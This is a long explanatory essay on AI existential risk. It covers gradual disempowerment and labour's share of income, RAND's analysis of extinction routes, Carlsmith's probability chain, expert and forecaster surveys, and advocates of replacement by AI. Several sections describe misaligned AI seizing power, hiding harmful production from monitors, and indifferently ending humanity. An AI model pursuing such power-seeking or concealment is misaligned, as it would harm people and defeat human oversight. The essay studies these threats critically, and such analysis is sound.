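Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on these systems to correct one another. If firms stop paying wages, the state can tax them and pay everyone an income, but this moves the problem to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing. One that lives on AI profits no longer depends on its citizens, even though they depend on it for their income. Meanwhile, the firms that gain from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

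Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more art and reach larger audiences than before, yet have little influence over the states around them. In the absolute case, people struggle to get food, housing or basic freedoms in an economy that looks rich in the statistics.

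Relative loss can still be disempowerment in the full sense if it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three steps: authority passes to AI, people become less able to act on their own behalf, and then they lose any realistic way to reverse this. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe the first two. They argue that the loss would be permanent because people would need economic, political or cultural power to reverse it, and they would be losing all three at once.

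### Would there still be paid work?

Comparative advantage is economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Suppose an hour of AI time does the work of ten human hours in bookkeeping and a thousand in drug research. If AI time is limited, it makes sense to use it on drug research and leave the bookkeeping to people, even though AI is better at both. People can therefore always find work at some wage.

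The trouble is that the wage may be tiny. If an AI hour costs $1 and does ten hours of bookkeeping, no employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to do it. A 40-hour week would bring in $4. In general,

highest human wage = price of an AI hour / human hours of work it replaces

The price of an AI hour depends on how scarce computing power is. If drug companies are bidding $500 for that hour, the bookkeeper can earn up to $50. If firms build enough chips to bring the price down to $1, the limit is 10 cents. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, generalises this result to a world where computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

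A wage of 10 cents wouldn't necessarily mean poverty, because prices would fall too. Ten cents buys six minutes of AI time, enough to do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour or the drug research a person does in 100 hours. If making goods took only labour, the bookkeeper could buy at least as much as when people did everything. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

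But food and housing also take land, energy and materials. Say the bookkeeper earns 80 cents for an eight-hour day, and a data-centre owner will pay $2 a day for the land and energy needed to feed one person. The bookkeeper can't afford to eat, even though legal advice and films cost almost nothing. Comparative advantage does not rule this out. Kulveit and colleagues think this competition for resources is the main way a relative loss could become absolute.

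The limit on wages also applies only to work that AI can do and that customers will accept from a machine. Some people will pay more for a human nurse or priest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, which has often been harder to automate than reasoning. If production needs some physical task that no robot can do, and that kind of work has a weight of 20% in output, workers keep 20% of income however much AI grows, but this assumes that robots never learn the task.

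### Rising pay, shrinking share

Wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that wages fall to zero as AI capital grows without limit, but this doesn't follow from the production formula it uses. Here is a simple version of that formula, with L for human labour and K for AI capital:

output = (√L + √K)²

With one unit of AI capital and one unit of human work, output is 4. If employers pay workers what an extra unit of work would add, workers get 2, which is half. With 100 units of AI capital and the same amount of work, output is 121 and workers get 11. Their pay has risen more than fivefold, but their share of output has dropped to 9%.

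More detailed models show the same pattern for moderate amounts of AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that, with its standard values, a 10% increase in AI raises real wages but lowers labour's share by about 1%, or roughly half a percentage point. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would currently raise average wages, though it could hurt workers in some sectors and increase inequality.

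These results differ from the 10-cent bookkeeper example because they rest on a different assumption. In the formula, extra AI capital always makes human work more valuable, as a better tractor does for a farmer, whereas the bookkeeping AI does the same job as the person. Real economies will have some of both, and the mix can change. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. So rising pay in the early years would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence about pay in later years.

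### Owning the machines

People who own AI can live on its earnings even if their own work is worth nothing. The interviewer Rob Wiblin raised this point with David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, saying that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits go to humans, who will be richer than ever. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output would equal everything produced today, which would be plenty to support people who own nothing.

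Whether they would get that tenth is a political question. Ownership of capital is very unequal, and most people have little beyond their ability to work. Even for the rich, ownership may not preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who draws a comparison with the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but lost their dominance to entrepreneurs. Their loss was relative, since they didn't starve. An owner who can't understand what an AI manager is doing may also have only nominal control, and property rights depend on the state's willingness to enforce them.

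*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, and using the revenue to soften the economic damage from AI. It argues that governments should pass the tax soon, while they still have reason to care what citizens think. It bases this warning on "rentier states", which live on oil income instead of taxes on work, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services while giving citizens little say. The oil states are therefore better evidence that people can lose influence, or never gain it, than that they will become poor. Norway is rich in oil too, but it was a stable democracy before it found any, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives make a difference.

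### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that technology made redundant. The economic historian Gregory Clark notes that the number of working horses in England peaked only in 1901, at 3.25 million, long after railways and steam engines arrived, because a busier economy needed more horses for short trips and farm work. Then engines became small enough to do those jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were still working. Clark points out that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed.

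This real-life example of the comparative advantage problem shows that a worker can benefit from a century of new machines and still lose out to the next one. Past automation created new jobs for humans, but that doesn't guarantee future automation will.

The replacement of horses by motor vehicles doesn't show that people will be displaced too. Horses couldn't own shares in motor companies, vote or go on strike. They weren't customers either, so nobody lost sales when they stopped working. Breeders produced fewer foals when demand fell, whereas people don't have children to meet the needs of employers. Most of these differences depend on property and political rights, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken, so the analogy can't settle the dispute either way. Horses also lost their place in the economy without going extinct.

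### From lost influence to extinction

Several more things would have to happen before gradual disempowerment killed everyone. AI-run industry, including mines, chip factories and power stations, would have to keep running without human workers, or it would break down as people disappeared. It would also have to take or ruin something people can't live without. Besides rising land and energy prices, Kulveit and colleagues mention suppliers that stop making goods for people because AI customers are more profitable. They also cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who has warned of pollution, resource depletion and war in an economy that no longer needs people.

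Then owners, voters and governments would all have to fail to set aside enough for human survival. This is more plausible if they have already lost their influence, and keeping people alive takes a lot of resources. Farming alone uses nearly half of the world's habitable land. Finally, the process would have to reach people who live outside the market. A family that grows its own food won't starve when bread becomes too expensive, so somebody or something would have to take its land or poison it.

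Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible, and they argue for it much more briefly than for the loss of influence. An AI economy that is indifferent to people might leave some of them alone where their land isn't worth using.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues model the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that slows things down, such as protest, new laws and stubbornness. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. AI has already provoked hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and a Hollywood writers' strike. Many of the workers now at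 risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. He expects some countries to hold back on AI and others to split into hostile camps for and against it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, so a forecast of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

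The charge of passivity is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They propose human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They think limits on AI will mostly delay the process, because a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict, beyond suggesting that AI-equipped police could prevent it.

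Two earlier papers suggest why people might not resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise the loss of a job or a vote, but a change in culture also changes what they want. Someone who has grown up with an AI companion may not feel that anything is missing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments will keep rushing to address visible crises while people slowly lose power. Both mechanisms are believable, but neither rules out a backlash, because people who like their AI companions can still be furious about losing their income.

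Timing probably matters more. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 because the studios still needed writers. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers' work. The Luddites lost even though their labour still had some value, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. Resistance therefore makes uninterrupted disempowerment less likely, but it helps most if it comes early.

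### Delegation and pay in 2025 and 2026

Evidence on how far people hand their own judgement to AI is thin. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for cases in which the AI might distort a person's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values, such as by writing an emotional message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of them. Such cases are also much smaller in scale than the loss of control over a society. The study links the two by suggesting that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well.

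The data on pay is much better. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers received 52.8% of business output in wages and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Popular Information reports that this was the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000. On a broader measure, which counts all income earned in the country, the workers' share had fallen to 49.6% by the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

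The fall in workers' share of income fits the theory, but much of it happened before AI could do office work. *Resolving the automation paradox* reports a drop from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. GDN Online attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation. AI may be adding to it now. Scheid (2026) partly credits AI for the higher productivity that has outpaced wages. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) treats the size of AI's effect as an open question, and quotes a JPMorgan economist who finds that returns on capital rose to a higher level after the pandemic.

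The recent decline in labour's share is also slow compared with the fall to zero in Restrepo's model. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an official data series, shows the share falling by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, in the year to the third quarter. If it kept falling by the same number of points each year, it would reach zero in about 60 years. AI could speed this up a great deal, but the figures don't yet show that.

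Labour's share of income is also an incomplete measure of human influence. A firm could keep all its staff on full pay while an AI system chose its products, suppliers and investments, and labour's share wouldn't change. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

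## Could AI kill every human, and how likely do experts think it is?

People could lose all their influence and still number in the billions. Extinction is much harder to bring about, because everyone would have to die, including submarine crews, Antarctic researchers and people on remote islands.

### The RAND study

In 2025 a three-person team at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could kill every human. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. The team asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and ignored any disaster that left survivors, as Vermeer (2025) explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American.

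They largely ruled out nuclear war. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. The team judged that several diseases together could kill nearly everyone exposed to them. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way.

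Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that making them on a huge scale could leave nowhere habitable. An AI system would have to hide the production from international monitoring.

The original hypothesis therefore narrowly failed. Vermeer says extinction would be immensely hard to cause and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

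The first requirement doesn't fit the argument from indifferent goals. A mining company that drains a lake isn't trying to kill the fish. Similarly, an AI-run industry that kept expanding could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Vermeer's claim about accidents is convincing for a sudden disaster that people could interrupt, but less so for a slow one that they could no longer stop.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, makes a similar reply in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that an AI system that had taken control would not need to hurry. Past genocides show that killing a population takes little technology once the killers control the territory. Isolated communities would then only delay extinction. This is a good account of how the last survivors might die, but it assumes that AI has already gained complete and permanent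 control, which is the hardest part to establish.

### Why would every safeguard fail?

Sienicki and Sienicki break the disaster route into steps. A harmful process has to start, affect the real world, spread widely and overcome attempts to stop it. The catastrophe then has to defeat people's efforts to survive or recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. For example, an AI system breaking into a power company's computers would be evidence for the first two steps. It would not show whether engineers could run the grid by hand, or whether everyone without electricity would die.

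Intervention could fail because people noticed the problem too late, because the system was running in many places at once, or because they depended on it so heavily that switching it off would itself be disastrous. Killing everyone would be harder, since people live in very different places and some need little modern infrastructure. Recovery depends on what the survivors still have. Two catastrophes could kill the same number of people but lead to very different futures if only one destroyed the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild.

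These protections shouldn't be treated as independent. The government that inspects AI companies may also run the hospitals and food reserves, so a disaster that paralysed it would weaken both prevention and recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki also compare the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's capacity to control them, though nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. If AI's abilities grow faster, the gap widens, but control hasn't necessarily failed, because the safeguards may have started with a large margin. Conversely, a gap that stays the same could already be unsafe.

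### Methods that nobody has listed

A superhuman adversary might use a method that isn't on anybody's list. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with their chess analogy, and there is some historical support for it. In 1900, nobody listing ways to destroy a city would have included the atomic bomb. RAND's kind of analysis can therefore show that extinction is possible but can't rule it out.

An unknown method would still have to obey the laws of physics. It would probably also need energy, equipment and time, and people might notice it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) supposes that machines are superintelligent and want to take over, but says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how this would lead to the death of every human. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about how wars work.

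Marcus is right that motive and intelligence don't guarantee a method. An AI system might find a method we don't know about, but that possibility is a reason to be unsure whether it would succeed, not to be nearly certain that it would.

### Would an indifferent AI leave people alone?

If AI took control and had nothing against people, it might have to give up very little to spare them. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI civilisation could leave us that share and capture all the rest. For someone earning $50,000 a year, the same fraction would be about two thousandths of a cent.

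Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, argues against the view that everyone would almost certainly die, because keeping humans alive would take an AI few of its resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about 50% of people would die on average and there would be a 25% chance of extinction. For both figures to hold, takeovers that didn't cause extinction would have to kill about a third of people on average.

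Greenblatt accepts that industrial expansion would kill everyone if AI kept full power and had no motive to keep people alive. He hopes a very weak motive would be enough to save them. But an AI with no such motive wouldn't spend even two thousandths of a cent on sparing people, just as builders destroy ants' nests they could move in ten minutes. Sparing people would also slow industrial growth more in the early years, when all the factories were on Earth and would have to limit their heat or pollution.

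An AI that was interested in people might still harm them, as a butterfly collector kills the butterflies he is interested in. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* includes the possibility that AI might develop its own preferences about humans because they featured so heavily in its training, and might kill them or change them beyond recognition. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor, but doesn't dismiss it.

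Fighting between people and AI could be more dangerous than what came afterwards. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back if factories were slowly making the planet uninhabitable, unless they had lost all their power almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with less chance of anything in between. If he is right, it matters less that an AI system would give up little by sparing people, because their determined resistance would give it a reason to kill them.

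All of this makes extinction less likely than takeover, though nobody knows by how much. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It takes as its starting point the frequency of types of past event that an AI takeover or extinction might resemble, and it estimates an expected degree of AI control over the world that is far higher than the chance of extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough, and the answer depends heavily on which events seem similar enough to include.

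### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk step by step. He split the argument into six claims that would all have to come true by 2070, and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
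|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that look attractive but do seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
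| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation gives a probability of disempowerment, not extinction. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Small changes to the probability of each step are enough to produce an increase that large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the original probabilities (and capping the last at 100%) gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten gives 1.6%.

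Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps pushes the final estimate down. People hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely, but six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and ten multiply to 35%. Someone could make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Steps that share a cause create another problem. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of being hard to align. If it is hard, each of three steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, so multiplying them gives 12.5%. But the real chance of all three is

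0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to align, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. Carlsmith did ask for estimates of this kind, but it is difficult to imagine that several unlikely things have already happened and then judge how likely the next one is.

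Errors can also push the answer up, because a detailed story often sounds more believable than a vague one, and people may give every step too high a number. A chain like this leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using obedient AI to kill. Its main advantage is that it shows where people disagree, since two people who both say "5%" may disagree about almost every step.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

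AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. In one version of the question, researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another version covered the same outcome only if it was caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

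The narrower question, about losing control of AI, shouldn't have produced a higher number, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Nobody contradicted themselves, since the researchers gave different people different versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers are sensitive to framing choices that seem unimportant.

Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance of an extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction, was 5% in both years, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers did not become more pessimistic even though the date by which they saw an even chance of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes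 at least a 5% chance.

The surveys have had many critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the distant future distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. This complaint is more about the attention the question gets than about the answers. The answers themselves could be skewed if researchers who feel strongly about the danger are more likely to respond. AI Impacts compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the bias, because researchers of the same age and country can hold opposite opinions.

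Grace and colleagues also point out that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting. A 2022 tournament addressed this by including "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues give medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, an eightfold difference. We can't simply trust the superforecasters more, because being good at predicting next year's elections may not help much in predicting what will happen by 2100.

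### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The newest large forecast is about mass death instead of extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

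| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt new safety rules before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 a smaller AI-driven disaster would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster said 70%.

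The choice between the slow and rapid columns therefore matters a great deal, and events since then favour the rapid one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That was 14 years before the forecast's deadline, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Mathematics may be a special case, because computers can check proofs automatically and the work doesn't require building robots.

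Users of the forecasting website Metaculus are less worried. In March 2026, their mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about three percentage points from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The paper compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six, including about ten points from AI, and describes both as probabilities of extinction. But Ord's figure covers any existential catastrophe, including a permanent collapse with survivors, so part of the gap comes from comparing different outcomes.

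Experts asked about the near future tend to name dangers other than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three types of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Specialists who chose these risks could still worry that superhuman AI will cause extinction after 2030.

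In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Models that cost more, and so are probably more capable, gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk thinks the models were mostly repeating what people have written, including the polls themselves. Their agreement is therefore no reason to believe that the true figure is 10%, and someone who asks a chatbot could wrongly conclude that experts agree.

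### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. In a post that passed 150 million views within days, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone this decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

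Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He worries about later systems that improve themselves, and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned.

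A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Yann LeCun, who had already argued that AI has no drive to dominate, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, deluded (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Marcus accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and that Coxon was in a position to know what his colleagues thought, but denied that skill at building AI makes someone an expert on the rest of the world. He also complained that a decade of such warnings had made AI companies richer, because investors put in more money each time they hear the technology could end the world.

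The statements are good evidence that fear of extinction is common inside these companies and isn't just a sales pitch, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI will cause it. Insiders see unreleased models and know which safety problems remain unsolved, so their view of the technology deserves more weight than most people's. But Anthropic has always attracted people who were worried about AI, and colleagues who talk every day don't form their opinions independently. Hubinger also didn't explain how he reached his number, so nobody can tell whether he disagrees with the superforecasters about how fast AI will improve, how hard it is to align or how easily it could kill people.

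### Why the estimates are so far apart

Many of the best-known numbers answer different questions.

| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
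| Carlsmith, first estimate | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% | Carlsmith |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | Maxwell |

The last two rows both give 10%, but Hubinger's estimate is far more pessimistic because it is for a much worse outcome by a much earlier date and doesn't assume rapid progress. The gap between him and the superforecasters is even larger, too large for different definitions to explain. If the risk were the same every year, his 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year, more than 200 times the roughly 0.005% a year implied by the superforecasters' 0.38% between 2022 and 2100.

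The way people express small probabilities also affects the estimates they give. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, but a median about 750,000 times lower when they answered with odds of one in some number. Specialists are more used to small probabilities, but anyone answering in percentages may still choose 1% or 5% just to mean "unlikely".

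Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, nicknamed "P(doom)", run from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of the disagreement comes from what people have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Lack of reading can't explain all of the disagreement, since critics such as Thorstad know the arguments in detail and still find them weak. People who are already frightened are also more likely to study AI safety, so their fear may have led them to the reading.

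Experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Those forecasts mostly concerned AI progress over years or decades. There are no past cases of human extinction to learn from, so people rely on their general outlook. Someone who starts from the fact that humanity has survived every previous technology will give a lower number than someone who starts from what happened to less capable species.

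### What the numbers are good for

Nobody can check whether an extinction forecast was accurate. Human survival to 2100 would be consistent with a forecast risk of 0.4%, 10% or even 50%, and after extinction nobody would be left to check. Forecasts of nearer events are easier to test, and a group that is repeatedly surprised by the speed of AI progress should become less confident in its longer-term predictions too.

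Repeated surveys are useful for tracking opinion, as long as the wording stays the same. Estimates can also show whether a danger deserves attention. A 1% chance of extinction would mean 80 million deaths on average, so it would justify a lot of safety research even if the true figure were ten times lower. The case for policies with bigger downsides depends much more on the number. Halting AI development worldwide could cause deaths if it delayed new medicines, and the case for a halt is far stronger if the chance of extinction is 10% than if it is 0.4%.

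*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth, rather than how likely catastrophe is. The planner still needs an estimate of the risk, but knowing the highest acceptable risk shows how accurate that estimate has to be. If the limit were 0.1%, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 10% would both reject the trade.

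Vermeer doubts that such predictions help policymakers much, and prefers measures that would be worth taking anyway. He recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and funding AI-safety research. He opposes shutting AI down because he thinks people greatly value its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That position is reasonable for someone who shares the superforecasters' estimate, but much harder to defend for someone who shares Hubinger's.

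## Would replacement by AI be a loss?

People who estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment usually assume that either would be a disaster. Hardly anyone disputes this about extinction, but replacement has had supporters for decades, including some leading AI researchers. They tend to claim that replacement is inevitable, natural, and good. One of these claims can be true without the others. Growing old, for example, is natural and, so far, inevitable, but most people would avoid it if they could.

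### The people who welcome it

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that humanity's "artificial progeny" would take its place. People inherit culture as well as genes, and they have stored more and more of that culture in books and computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they can carry the culture on without human bodies. Moravec didn't regard this as oblivion. He also thought ordinary death was devastating, because so much of what a mind has learned is lost when it dies.

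In a later essay, *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagines a gentle version in which robot companies pay taxes that fund a pension for everyone, and the retirement age falls gradually towards birth. Only people can vote, and engineers build the robots to enjoy their work and obey the law. Anyone who wants to become superhuman must give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with enough money to settle in space. Nobody has to die, but the arrangement relies on voters controlling companies far cleverer than they are, and Moravec expects those companies to manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". He also cites Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of how pleasant life without necessary work can be, whereas those who fear gradual disempowerment cite oil states as a warning.

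Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, discussed "succession" to AI in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He sees it as a move from replication, in which parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, to design, in which engineers can understand and change the minds they make. He ranks this move with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. He says people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. His contrast doesn't fit today's AI very well, because developers produce their models by training and can't interpret the result.

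In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, predicts that AI systems will spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He argues that space is hostile to humans but suits robots, and that it has far more resources than Earth. He expects that people who upload their minds to join in will have to change beyond recognition to keep up. He thinks that's fine, because he sees humans as one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity, not as "the crown of creation". In a 2024 talk, he said he expected the near future to be centred on humans, with AI leaving them behind only in the long run.

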